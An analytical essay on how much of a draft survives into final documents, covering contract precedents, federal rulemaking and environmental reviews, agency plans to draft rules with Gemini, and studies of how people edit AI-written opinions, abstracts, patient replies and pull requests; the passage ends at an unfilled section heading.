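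The same clause can be both copied and churned, although Jennejohn and colleagues describe the two as rival theories, with some scholars arguing that contract terms are frozen and others that lawyers constantly overwork them. Lawyers may edit a clause's wording in every deal and never ask whether it should be there. Its text survival is then low, but the decision to include it survives indefinitely, even if no living lawyer remembers making it.

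Outsiders can't easily tell which clauses have lost their purpose. *Consequential Damages Clauses* (2024) examines contract terms that exclude certain losses from the compensation one side can claim. The paper acknowledges that judging whether a clause suits a particular deal requires knowing more about the deal, so it looks instead for terms that are likely to defeat its aims, such as words whose meaning is unclear even to courts.

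### Drafting from precedents with AI

AI tools can copy precedents much faster than a junior lawyer. One common design searches a collection of old contracts for relevant clauses and gives them to a language model to adapt. *ACORD* notes that this imitates what lawyers already do. Starting from existing clauses should produce more reliable wording than generating the text without them, but the model may also repeat whatever earlier lawyers copied without thinking.

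Melissa Sawyer, who co-heads the mergers practice at the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, thinks easy copying has already made merger agreements worse. In *Merger Agreements Are Too Long* (November 2025), she recalls that the average agreement for a public company was about 50 pages in 2000, and writes that it has since more than doubled in length. A deal team now begins by collecting agreements from the other side, its competitors and its law firm. The team can then use software, which increasingly includes AI, to quickly assemble the pieces into what Sawyer calls "Frankenstein drafts."

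According to Sawyer, this process almost always adds text rather than removing it. A 2009 American Bar Association study analyzed five customary exceptions to the MAC clause, and by 2024 the list had more than tripled. Lawyers also add text in response to recent events. Since the pandemic, nearly every agreement has mentioned pandemics, and many now include a statement about sexual misconduct. Sawyer argues that such additions often stay after the concern behind them has faded.

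Sawyer is writing from experience and doesn't measure how much AI has contributed. Agreements were getting longer well before language models could draft them. Some of the additions are useful. After the Tiffany dispute, for example, a seller has good reason to want "pandemic" in the list of exceptions.

*Why Have M&A Contracts Grown?* (2016), by the Harvard law professor Coates, examines two decades of growth in merger contracts and identifies new terms that seemed useful. One was the top-up option, which lets a buyer who has acquired most of a company's shares buy enough newly issued shares to complete the merger without a shareholder vote. Deals with this option closed about 18 days, or roughly 30%, sooner and were more likely to close. Lawyers may have used it mainly in deals that were already going well, but a drafter who cut every recent addition to shorten the contract would have lost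 it.

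## How much of an agency's draft survives into the final document?

An American government agency usually both drafts and approves its own documents. It reads outsiders' objections and decides what to change. Outsiders can later sue, but they can't edit the draft or withhold approval. When little of a draft survives, the agency has revised its own text, and its reasons may have nothing to do with the objections.

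### From proposed rule to final rule

To issue a binding rule, a federal agency usually has to follow a procedure called notice and comment. It publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and anyone may send comments. After considering them, the agency publishes the final rule and explains its basis and purpose. The final rule can differ from the proposal, but courts require it to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, meaning that readers of the proposal should have been able to anticipate the change.

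According to the Department of Transportation's *Logical Outgrowth Memorandum*, courts settled on this test because it stops an agency from proposing one rule and adopting an unrelated one, but still lets the agency make some changes in response to comments without starting a new round each time. In a 2022 case, a drone user objected that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had favored air pressure for measuring altitude in its proposal but chose GPS in the final rule. The court allowed the change because the FAA had asked for comments on both methods.

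The test makes it safer for an agency to drop a proposed requirement than to add a new one. The memorandum lists partial adoption of a proposal among the changes that courts accept, but a requirement that nobody could have foreseen may need another round of comments. Agencies also have a reason to mention several options in the proposal, because they can then choose any of them later.

### What happens to each obligation

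*Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule* (Leahey, 2026) counts individual obligations, whereas most research on rulemaking compares whole documents. An obligation here is a sentence that tells someone what they must, must not or may do, such as "the operator must inspect the equipment". Software extracted the obligations from rules published between 2016 and 2026 and compared them across 954 pairs of proposed and final rules.

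Only 32% of the proposed obligations survived in recognizable form. About 13,700 disappeared, and about 2,050 reappeared in modified form. The final rules also contained about 6,700 obligations with no counterpart in the proposals. Only 0.6% of the surviving obligations changed in force, such as between "must" and "may".

Agencies differed widely in what share of their proposed obligations they kept in the final rules. The Treasury kept about 57% and the Interior Department about 19%. Leahey can't identify the cause, but suggests that some agencies may do more of their revising before they publish a proposal. Czech ministries do most of theirs before a bill reaches parliament. If the Treasury also revises early, its high survival rate wouldn't have to mean that it ignores comments.

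Leahey concludes that notice and comment works more like a filter than like editing, because agencies remove proposed obligations more than six times as often as they modify them. An interest group that spends weeks on the wording of one clause may be wasting its time, since the agency may well delete the clause. If the agency replaces it with a new obligation, the group may get no chance to comment on the replacement.

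### Selecting or editing?

It isn't clear whether Leahey's 32% includes the modified obligations. The post describes them as surviving "unchanged" in one place and in "syntactically recognizable form" in another. If 32% is a share of all the obligations, rather than an average of the rates for each rule, the published counts imply the following:

| | Modified obligations count as survivors | They don't count |
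|---|---|---|
| Proposed obligations in total | about 20,100 | about 23,200 |
| Kept unchanged | 22% | 32% |
| Modified | 10% | 9% |
| Removed | 68% | 59% |
| Share of the final rules' obligations that are new | 51% | 41% |

Removal is the most common outcome on both readings, but some of the 13,700 removals must be rewrites. If an agency rewords an obligation so heavily that the two versions no longer match, the software counts one obligation as removed and another as new.

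Leahey acknowledges this but replies that the matching tolerates a lot of rewording. The counts partly support that reply. If each rewrite turned one old obligation into one new one, about 5,800 of the 6,700 new obligations (87%) would have to be rewrites miscounted as new before modifications equaled removals. That share seems high. But an agency can also merge three old obligations into one new sentence, and then fewer miscounted rewrites would be enough.

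Wrong pairings could be a bigger problem. FR Tracker's *Proposed ↔ Final Rule Pairs*, an early list on Leahey's project website, has 29 pairs, some plainly mistaken. It matches a proposal about the airspace at Birch Creek with a final rule about Washburn, North Dakota, and a single proposal about Gulfstream aircraft with five different final rules. Every final rule on the list came out within 24 days of its supposed proposal, which is seldom enough time to collect and consider comments.

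The software had matched most of those 29 pairs by title. The 954 pairs in the study may be matched much more accurately, since Leahey describes using docket identifiers and similar data. Still, wrong pairs would produce the same pattern that Leahey found, because most of the proposal's obligations would seem to vanish and most of the final rule's would seem new. If a quarter of the pairs were wrong and had nothing in common, the survival rate among the correct pairs would be about 43% (32% / 0.75), assuming that proposals in the correct and wrong pairs were equally long.

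The long preamble that explains each rule could also distort the counts. In a proposal, the preamble includes instructions for commenters, such as that they must include the docket number, and the final rule doesn't need these. Leahey doesn't mention excluding preambles. If the software searched them, some of the obligations that disappeared were never part of the proposed regulation.

Agencies probably remove more obligations than they edit. But 32% is likely too low an estimate of decision survival, because disguised rewrites and wrong pairs both lower the figure. The 0.6% is also a poor measure of decision survival, because an obligation to inspect a pipeline every month could become an obligation to inspect it every year and still be a "must".

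The study covers only proposals that led to a final rule. Leaving out those that agencies abandoned completely biases the results in the opposite direction, toward overstating how much of a draft survives.

### Do public comments cause the changes?

An agency can drop an obligation because of a comment, a new administration or its own second thoughts, and comparing the draft with the final text doesn't show which. Shapiro's *When Will They Listen?* starts instead from the comments, covering 708 issues that commenters raised about 12 rules from seven agencies. Each rule had an economic impact of at least $100 million. Agencies made changes on 42% of the issues, or about 25 per rule.

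Agencies agreed to 54% of requests to clarify a rule's wording, but to only 38% of requests to change its substance. They were about as likely to accept a request to make a rule stricter as a request to relax it. Economic arguments succeeded 29% of the time and legal arguments 14%, although legal arguments received the longest replies. It made no difference whether one commenter or several had raised the issue.

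The comments most likely to succeed therefore asked for an edit, which seems to conflict with Leahey's finding that edits are rare. But an agency can often clarify a rule by adding a definition or an explanation, without changing any obligation. The rules Shapiro studied were also among the most important and closely watched, and earlier research on less prominent rules found mixed and limited responses to comments.

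Shapiro also suggests that agencies may "over-propose", asking for more than they want so they can give some up and appear responsive. Suppose an agency wants two requirements, proposes three and drops the third after the public objects. Only two thirds of the draft survives, but the agency has got everything it wanted. The amount of revision therefore doesn't prove whether public comments influenced the agency or were neglected.

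### Draft and final environmental reviews

Under the National Environmental Policy Act, federal agencies must study the environmental effects of projects they build, fund or permit. If the effects could be significant, the agency publishes a draft environmental impact statement, typically takes comments for 45 days, and then publishes a final statement. The law requires a "hard look" at the effects but doesn't oblige the agency to choose the least harmful option.

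Ulibarri, Scott and Perez-Figueroa (2019), in *How does stakeholder involvement affect environmental impact assessment?*, compared draft and final statements for 27 water and energy projects in California. They trained software to sort sentences by the type of impact discussed, such as water, habitat or climate change. If agencies acted on comments, the subjects that worried commenters should have taken up a larger share of the final statement than of the draft.

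The drafts had a median length of 475 pages. The main text grew by a median of 23 pages in the final versions, but the emphasis on different impacts did not change substantively.

However, this doesn't measure how much of the text or the decision survived. An agency could rewrite every sentence about fish, or choose a smaller dam to protect them, and still devote the same share of the statement to fish. Ulibarri and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the breadth of attention rather than its depth. They also left out the appendices, where agencies typically put their responses to comments.

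Preparing a statement may affect a project more than the finished document does. Ulibarri and colleagues cite Hansen and colleagues (2013), who found that the statement itself had little effect on regulators' decisions, but that the working group formed to prepare it did influence them. If so, much of the influence came before there was a draft to compare with the final document.

### Text from earlier projects

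Parts of a draft statement may be older than the project it describes. Scott, Marantz and Ulibarri (2022), in *Use of Boilerplate Language in Regulatory Documents*, looked for shared passages in 1,015 final statements that 22 agencies published between 2013 and 2020. They used local alignment, a type of search also used to find borrowed passages in state bills. When two agencies had filed nearly identical statements for one project, the researchers kept only the earlier one (Scott, Marantz and Ulibarri, *Plain-text conversions of U.S. Final Environmental Impact Statements from 2013-2020*, 2021), so the matches they found between statements come from separate reviews.

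Reused text appeared mostly where there was a clear reason for standard wording, or where two statements had the same authors or consulting firm. Agencies often hire private consultants to help write the statements, and a consultant can reuse paragraphs from one project in the next. Scott and colleagues conclude that agencies mostly do not treat the statements as a mere formality.

Hileman, Angst and colleagues (2021) are more worried. Their paper, *Recycled text and risk communication in natural gas pipeline environmental impact assessments*, compares how environmental reviews covered landslides for 46 large pipelines that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved between 1997 and 2019. Landslides are a serious risk for pipelines. In 2018, one ruptured the Leach XPress pipeline in West Virginia less than six months after the pipeline opened, and the gas exploded.

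Two of the reviews use similar wording for very different landslide risks. The Constitution Pipeline's planned route crossed no areas of high landslide risk, while the Mountain Valley Pipeline's crossed about 225 miles of them, more than any other route in the study. Both reviews begin the subject with "Several locations were identified as having" and then list the miles and level of risk in each state. Neither compares its pipeline with others, so a reader has to look up other projects' reviews to learn whether 152 risky miles in West Virginia is unusual.

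Even the promised precautions can be standard text. The reviews of the ETC Tiger Pipeline and the Midcontinent Express Pipeline describe the same special construction technique for slopes in nearly the same words, although the first pipeline crossed no high-risk areas and the second crossed about 85 miles of them. Several other reviews also contain the passage. Someone reading only one review could easily mistake the passage for a plan that engineers had made for that route.

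Not every pair was this similar. Hileman and colleagues estimated how similar two reviews should be, given the pipelines' locations, their landslide risk and the number of sentences about landslides. Only 7% of the pairs were more similar than expected. Reviews of riskier routes also tended to discuss landslides at greater length. Much of the recycled text came from reviews of about a dozen pipelines approved between 2006 and 2010, which suggests that the period or the team of writers mattered more than the terrain.

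The commission approved all 46 pipelines. It has rejected only two pipeline applications since 1999, about 0.4% of the total, and neither was rejected because of social or environmental risks. Hileman and colleagues suspect that the reviews are largely a formality. But they point out that companies have good reason to drop a hopeless project before paying for a review, which could partly explain the high approval rate.

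Reusing standard text saves an agency time and preserves what it learned from earlier projects. A template also helps organize the work of the specialists from several fields who write each review. Lawyers may already have checked the standard wording, which is useful because opponents often sue. Hileman and colleagues accept these advantages and don't treat reuse as evidence that the commission is neglecting its duties. When a template hides a risk, the remedy may be to improve the template, and they suggest a standard way to compare each project's risks with those of similar projects.

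### The plan to draft regulations with Gemini

In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation was planning to draft regulations with Google's language model Gemini. More than 100 employees had attended a demonstration in December. One of them recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could handle 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. At a later meeting, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said getting a draft rule out of Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes. The goal was to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. According to one staff member, the department had already used AI to draft a still-unpublished FAA rule.

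The 80% to 90% figure is a guess about labor, so we can't infer from it how much of Gemini's text or how many of its decisions would survive. At the demonstration, the presenter typed in a few keywords and Gemini produced something that looked like a proposed rule. But one employee noticed that it seemed to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, which is the part people have to obey, so Gemini had apparently written only the explanation of the rule.

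An agency gives its reasons for a rule in the preamble, and courts examine those reasons when someone challenges the rule. The presenter reportedly dismissed most of a preamble's contents as "word salad". But if a model writes the reasons from a few keywords, before officials have worked out what they want and why, they can't be the officials' reasons, though at best officials may adopt them afterward.

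Supporters mainly want to speed up the writing and revision of complex regulations, which can take months or years, and they see AI as a way to automate the tedious work. If a draft takes 20 minutes, their 30-day timetable still gives people nearly all of that time to question and rewrite it.

It is doubtful that staff would use the time that way. Zerzan told colleagues, "We want good enough" and "We're flooding the zone." If the department produces many more rules, its staff will have less time for each. The department had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since President Trump returned to office, including more than 100 lawyers. One employee understood the plan to mean that staff would "proofread this machine product".

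Critics inside and outside the department worry about safety because the department's rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and trains carrying toxic chemicals. Mike Horton, its former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules. Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, thought it made sense to experiment with the tools, but with a lot of skepticism, because producing many words isn't the same as making a good decision.

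A careless draft could also cancel out the time saved by writing it quickly. In *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, Ascher (2026) points out that courts can throw out a rule whose explanation contradicts the evidence or ignores an important part of the problem, mistakes a language model could easily make. Ascher also argues that an agency may break the law if it merely proofreads an AI's rule, though no court has tested this.

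### What has happened since

The Department of Transportation (2026) has since adopted a policy, dated August 26, 2026, that requires "a qualified and responsible employee" to review and validate AI results that go into a final action document. The policy doesn't specify how thorough the review must be, and it isn't clear whether a proposed rule counts as a final action document. The posted version gives the effective date as "JULY XX, 2026", so whoever approved it seems to have missed an unfilled placeholder.

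*AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reports that the department also uses AI agents later in the process, to sort public comments and detect their sentiment. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a similar tool that classifies comments as supporting or opposing a proposal.

Officials have long relied on others to sort comments. In Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026), the regulation scholar Cary Coglianese, speaking at an event, recalls that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces into categories. But if AI writes the proposal and also summarizes the objections, an official may decide without reading the original evidence or objections. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights warned at the same event that officials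 could also tell the software to ignore comments that mention race or gender.

The Treasury has also reported a tool that can identify regulations to repeal and draft regulatory documents, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). In Leahey's data, the Treasury's proposals kept an unusually large share of their obligations, so anything an AI writes into them may be more likely to become law.

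Staff at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led, proposed using AI to help eliminate half of all federal regulations. A DOGE associate built a tool called SweetREX, which can choose rules to repeal, draft the proposal, analyze the comments and draft the final rule. Skerry writes in *Trump's AI-ification of the Rulemaking Process* that human oversight is at the agency's discretion, and that it is unclear whether DOGE ever used the tool.

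According to a post on Notice & Comment, the blog that also published Leahey's study, staff at the Department of Housing and Urban Development and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had to justify in writing any disagreement with the AI's recommendations. Such a requirement makes changing a draft more work, so staff will probably approve more drafts that they would rather have changed.

According to another post on Notice & Comment, the large number of rule changes DOGE had expected to send for White House review had not yet appeared. Two senior technology officials told ProPublica that they doubted the Transportation Department's claim to be leading a wider federal effort, and one called it "a marketing thing".

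Outsiders can't easily find out how many rules began as AI drafts. Agencies are using AI to write regulations but don't acknowledge it in specific rulemakings, according to Dooling's summary of a forthcoming article in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). The Transportation Department's policy is to delete prompts and AI outputs after seven days, although staff must first archive anything that counts as an official record. If nobody saves Gemini's first draft in time, no one will be able to measure how much of it survives, as is already the case for police reports written with Axon's tool.

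The public has rarely known which employees, contractors or lobbyists wrote a regulation. Dooling argues that this may have been acceptable while people could reasonably assume that agencies controlled the writing of their rules, but that AI has completely undermined that assumption.

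## How much do people change what AI writes for them?

Once people decide to use an AI draft, they usually change little of it. But many ignore the draft if they have the choice, and in programming, at least, people leave human drafts unchanged about as often as AI drafts. An edit rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many AI drafts people threw away and how heavily they edit human drafts.

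### Opinion writing

People know their own opinions better than any drafter does, so they should be good at correcting a draft that states them. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,501 UK adults in June and July 2025. For each of three political statements (for example, that Britain should make COVID-19 vaccination compulsory), the writers rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote its own version from the rating, the list or the paragraph. The researchers asked the writers to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion.

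Writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and most of those edits were small. The median edited paragraph had a Levenshtein ratio of 0.96 when compared with the AI's version, which is a change of about five words in a 125-word paragraph. Roughly 88% of all the paragraphs (the 77% that nobody edited, plus half of the rest) kept at least 96% of the AI's text.

The AI's paragraphs may have been good. The writers preferred the AI's version to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better. They had already written their own, so choosing the AI's saved them no work.

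But the AI's paragraphs gave readers a different impression of the writers. Röttger and colleagues had 10,017 other people rate the paragraphs without telling them that AI might be involved. They compared each writer's own paragraph with the AI's paragraph, with any edits, and left out the 16% of cases where the writer preferred their own. The table shows some of the differences on a scale from 0 to 100.

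| Readers' impression | Change with AI |
|---|---|
| The text is informative | +23.4 |
| The writer is optimistic | +9.6 |
| The text is clear | +9.5 |
| The writer is confident | +7.8 |
| The writer's opinion is extreme | +4.5 |
| The writer is open to changing their mind | −0.8 |
| The writer is angry | −3.7 |

Readers also thought the writers were more privileged. The odds that a reader placed a writer in a higher education bracket were about five times as high with AI, and the odds for a higher income bracket were about four times as high.

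Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of writers with the writers' descriptions of themselves, and found that AI made the impressions less accurate. Better writing could in principle have made them more accurate, since someone who writes badly may seem less sure of their views than they are. AI also made the writers seem more alike. Those whose own paragraphs sounded unconfident seemed about 18 points more confident with AI, while those who already sounded confident gained fewer than 3 points.

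How much readers' impressions shifted depended on what the writer gave the model, and hardly at all on the choice of model. Impressions shifted by 10.5 points on average when the model had only the writer's rating, and still shifted by 4.8 points when it had the writer's full paragraph and instructions to rewrite it.

Most writers said they didn't want AI to make them seem more extreme, yet they left the paragraphs alone. To test whether they hadn't noticed, the researchers warned some of a new group of 669 writers about such effects before they edited. The warnings had no detectable effect on how often they edited. We would expect this if people correct a slant only when it's worth the effort. A paragraph that sounds slightly too sure of itself throughout has no single wrong sentence to fix, so a writer would have to rework all of it to make it a few points less extreme.

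The problem was also difficult to fix in the model. Telling the model to preserve the writer's stance made no clear difference. A more successful method was to generate several versions and have software, trained on the readers' ratings, pick the one that would come across most like the writer's own paragraph. This cut the extra extremeness by more than half, but the share of writers who preferred the AI's paragraph fell from 59% to 49%, probably because the method also made the writers sound less confident and less clear.

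The writers were paid volunteers with nothing at stake, and people may edit more when a text will appear under their name. The low edit rate does show that even people who know exactly what a text should say will approve one that misrepresents them a little. It doesn't show that the draft determined their opinions, because the writers had settled on those before they saw it.

### Scientific abstracts

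Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, gave people a financial reason to edit. They recruited 297 people with a background in computer science to each edit three abstracts from papers that leading conferences had published in 2024. Some edited the original abstracts, and others edited versions that GPT-4o had written from the same papers. Everyone earned $15, plus another $15 if at least two of three reviewers accepted a randomly chosen one of their three edited abstracts. The researchers told only some participants whether a human or an AI had written the text.

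The table shows how many characters the editors changed on average, measured by Levenshtein distance.

| | Source hidden | Source disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Human abstract | 310 | 248 |
| AI abstract | 245 | 211 |

When editors didn't know whether a person or an AI had written an abstract, they changed about 65 fewer characters, or roughly ten words, in the AI abstracts than in the human-written ones. The difference is statistically significant but small compared with the variation between editors. When they knew the source, the difference was only 37 characters, small enough that it could be due to chance.

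Editors with doctorates, by contrast, changed the AI abstracts more than the human ones when they didn't know the source. Hazra and colleagues suggest that experienced writers notice the quirks of AI text, while less experienced ones mistake its fluency for quality. The editors did find the AI abstracts more readable on average, and they edited less when they found a text readable.

How much people edit depends on the task. The human-written abstracts came from papers that had already passed peer review at competitive conferences, but editors who didn't know this and were paid to improve the text still changed 310 characters in them. The British writers only had to make sure that a paragraph reflected their views, and they usually changed nothing. An office comparing edit rates should therefore first check that its staff had the same instructions.

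More editing didn't necessarily make an abstract more likely to be accepted. Reviewers accepted between 71% and 77% of the abstracts in each of the four groups. The highest rate was for AI abstracts whose editors knew the source, although these editors changed the fewest characters. The rate was lower for AI abstracts whose editors didn't know the source, but the difference may be due to chance. Hazra and colleagues suggest that editing effort helps explain the difference, because heavily edited abstracts did better overall. But the amount of editing can't be the reason, because the editors who knew the source changed less text.

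*Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the keystrokes from this experiment to see what the editing achieved. The researchers used 869 sessions, after dropping 22 in which the editor seemed to have used AI. Software scored each abstract on features such as how clearly its sentences show who did what and how well each sentence follows from the one before.

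Before editing, the AI abstracts had clearer and better-built sentences, while the human abstracts were more coherent as a whole. Both differences remained after editing, which averaged about 300 individual edits per session. Editors made the AI abstracts more concise but slightly less clear about who did what. Someone can therefore edit a draft heavily and still leave its characteristic strengths and weaknesses in place.

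Knowing the source also changed the kind of edits people made. Among editors with at least a master's degree, those who knew an abstract came from an AI did 16 percentage points less restructuring and 19 points more replacing of words and phrases. Disclosure had the opposite effect on edits to human abstracts. Da Silva and colleagues attribute this to a stigma against AI text. Telling experts that a machine wrote the draft made their edits more superficial, which a count of changed characters would not show.

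Editing also raised the style scores of weak passages and lowered those of strong ones. Part of this is probably regression to the mean, because a passage with an unusually high score is likely to score lower after almost any change. Neither paper measures whether editors changed what the abstracts claimed, so the results show how much of the text survived editing, not whether the decisions in it did.

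### Replies to patients

Clinicians answering patients can usually ignore the AI's draft, and mostly do, unlike the British writers and the abstract editors, who had to work from the text they received. Staff at NYU Langone Health in New York used 19.4% of drafts in a study of more than 55,000 patient messages from October 2023 to August 2024. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports that staff were more likely to use drafts that were short, readable and informative. Physicians preferred a concise, neutral tone, while support staff liked a warmer one.

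Doctors at a Dutch hospital, the University Medical Center Groningen, were more willing to start from a draft. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* covers 919 replies that 100 physicians sent between March and June 2024. GPT-4 wrote the drafts, and the physicians started from them in 58% of cases. But many then deleted nearly everything, and only 227 replies, a quarter of the total, matched the draft by 10% or more. The finding that clinicians kept about 86% of a draft's words applies only to these 227 replies.

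The figure of a quarter may be too low. The paper also reports that the 302 replies that started from a draft but fell below the 10% threshold contained a median of 58% of the draft's words. The drafts had about 50 words and the replies about 37, so a reply with 58% of the draft's words would consist mostly of the draft, which is hard to reconcile with a score below 10%. Physicians probably made substantial use of the draft in somewhere between 25% and 58% of replies.

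Use of the drafts also varied widely between departments. Neurologists started from the draft 95% of the time and oncologists 21%, although the model had the same instructions in every department. The researchers didn't ask the physicians why.

The hospital had told the model not to give medical advice, to comply with European rules on medical devices, so many of the drafts may have contained little of the decision the patient was waiting for. A physician could keep 86% of such a draft and still make the whole medical decision. In the paper's example, though, the draft did suggest that a patient recovering from norovirus wait three weeks before sending in a stool sample. The physician advised four weeks, explained what would happen if the result was high, and wished the patient well.

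### Which drafts enter the count?

When clinicians can choose whether to use AI drafts, edit statistics that cover only the drafts they used can make the drafts look better and more influential than they are. Suppose an AI drafts 100 replies, of which 25 share 85% of their words with what the clinician would have written anyway and 75 share 15%. If clinicians edit the 25 good drafts to match what they would have written and delete the rest, a study of the used drafts will find that 85% of the text survived. But the average overlap across all 100 drafts is about 33%, and patients read the same replies they would have read without the AI.

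In Groningen, when physicians started from a blank page, the median reply contained 16% of the words in the unused AI draft, compared with 86% in the 227 replies that used the draft. Physicians may have skipped drafts that didn't suit them, or the drafts may have led them to send text they wouldn't otherwise have written. Both probably happened, and the hospital could find out how much each contributed to the difference by hiding the draft from physicians for a random half of messages.

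The Dartmouth team avoided the selection problem by comparing AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written without seeing the drafts (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*). Their software checks the draft for content that matches each sentence of the clinician's reply, then works out what the clinician would have to delete and add to turn the draft into that reply.

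Gemini 2.5 Pro, when given instructions about what a good reply contains, was the best commercial model on a set of 100 partly synthetic messages. About 20% of its draft matched the clinician's reply, so the clinician would have to delete the other 80%. The draft covered about 43% of what the clinician wrote, which leaves 57% to write. Seegmiller and colleagues combine the 20% and 43% into a score of 0.26, which they interpret as 26% less editing.

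Clinicians' replies also made poor drafts for one another. For 40 of the messages, the team collected replies from three clinicians and tested how well one clinician's reply would serve as a draft for another, which gave a score of 0.24. Much of the mismatch is therefore ordinary disagreement between clinicians about what to tell a patient, which better models can't remove unless they learn each clinician's preferences. But some of it is specific to AI. Without special instructions, about 2% of the models' replies asked about symptoms, compared with 36% of the clinicians' replies.

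The estimate assumes that clinicians insist on exactly the reply they would have written themselves. But they may send a different reply if it is acceptable, so the estimate is closer to an upper limit on editing than to a forecast. If clinicians using these drafts edited far less than the estimate implies, that would suggest the drafts were changing the replies they send, for better or worse.

When Dartmouth announced the study in July 2026, it warned that physicians may spend more time editing AI replies than they would writing their own. The team didn't measure editing time but plans to in future work. Tim Burdick, a physician and co-author, said that colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages, and guessed that the drafts need to improve until physicians edit less than 30% of the content.

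The times measured in Groningen suggest that physicians take about as long to reply with a draft as without one. With a draft that they largely kept, they spent a median of 53 seconds reading before they began to reply and 74 seconds writing. Starting from a blank page, they spent 34 seconds reading and 88 seconds writing. The total time, from last opening the message to sending the reply, was about two and a half minutes either way. At NYU Langone, replies that started from a draft took 7% less time, but reviewing drafts, including ones that staff didn't use, often took up the time saved.

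All of these figures depend on the drafts. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians judged 51 sets of replies to cancer patients. They estimated that drafts from two systems run by their own institution would need less editing than those from Epic, whose medical records software also produced the drafts in Groningen, but they didn't edit any of the drafts.

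### Code

AI agents now write entire pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes to a project's code. Programmers have a formal procedure for approving them. Other people can comment on a pull request, ask for revisions or add their own. Someone in charge of the project then either merges it, which makes the changes part of the software, or closes it. On public projects, anyone can see the records.

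For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues read 364 merged pull requests by five AI agents on GitHub. In 288 of them (79.1%), they saw no sign that a reviewer had asked for a revision or changed the code. The agent revised its work in response to reviewers' feedback in 28 cases, and reviewers changed the code themselves in another 28. The remaining 20 were unclear.

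People may still have read the 288 requests, since Peralta and colleagues included only requests with at least one human comment. More than half of the 288 came from a single agent, OpenAI's Codex, whose merged requests almost never showed any revision (165 of 167 had none). Without Codex, the share of merged requests with no visible revision falls to 62%. For GitHub's Copilot, reviewers played a visible part in 29 of 49 merged requests. The agents may differ because they are used on different projects, or because some developers have the agent fix its code before they open the request, which would leave no record of the revision.

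Counting only merged requests creates the same selection problem as counting only the drafts that clinicians used. In the larger collection from which Peralta and colleagues drew their sample, projects had rejected 37% of the AI's requests. Rejection is a more drastic intervention than editing, but the edit rate for merged code doesn't include it. Rejection also doesn't always mean the draft was bad. In a sample of 353 rejections, the researchers could attribute only 36% to a failure by the agent. Others were duplicates or outdated, and a third had no visible reason.

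*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 567 pull requests written with Claude Code between February and April 2025 with 567 that the same developers had submitted to the same projects without it. Projects merged 84% of the AI requests and 91% of the human ones. Of the merged requests, 54.9% of the AI's and 58.5% of the humans' went in with no changes after the first version, a difference that could easily be chance. Requests that did need revision took a similar amount of work in both groups. In this comparison, the high survival rate of AI code mostly reflects how programmers review code in general.

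Many pull requests are merged without human review, whether AI or a person wrote them. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) covers pull requests from 2,860 GitHub projects up to February 2026. In the average project, 34.5% of merged requests written by AI and 30.5% of those written by people had no human review.

These averages don't show how quickly review habits changed, because they weight small and large projects equally and include the early months, when developers merged a lot of AI code unchecked. When Agarwal and colleagues counted every request equally, the share of AI requests merged without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% by February 2026, while the share for human requests stayed at about 14%. Developers also seemed to choose where to take the risk, since they skipped review much more often for AI-written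 tests than for AI-written bug fixes.

The clearer difference is in who reviews the requests. The table groups each project's merged requests by who took part in the review, then averages each group's share across projects.

| Who reviewed the request | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| No human | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the developer who submitted it | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
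| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

For AI-written code, the developer who submitted the request is usually the one who told the agent to write it. If that developer counts as the author, only about 25% of AI requests received an independent review, compared with 48% of human ones. If the agent counts as the author, the developer's review also counts as independent, and the AI share rises to about 66%. Agarwal and colleagues consider both readings defensible. The developer didn't write the code, so they may judge it more objectively, but they chose the task and probably want the result merged.

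*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) also supports this. It compares AI-written and human-written pull requests in the same projects, whether merged or not, and includes reviews by AI tools. Its figures imply that at least one human reviewed about 30% of the AI-written requests and 31% of the human-written ones. But among requests that had any review, 8% of the AI-written ones and 25% of the human-written ones were reviewed only by humans. About a quarter of the human comments on AI-written requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix an error or run a test, compared with less than 2% on human-written requests. A person who takes part in a review may therefore be directing another round of drafting rather than judging the code themselves.

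## Does keeping the AI's words mean keeping its judgment?

People can keep nearly all of an AI draft's wording and still overrule its conclusion. A university's cybersecurity team did this in about a third of its cases. But experiments with biased writing assistants show that people can also adopt the AI's judgment without noticing, even when they keep none of its words.

### A security team that kept the text and changed the verdict

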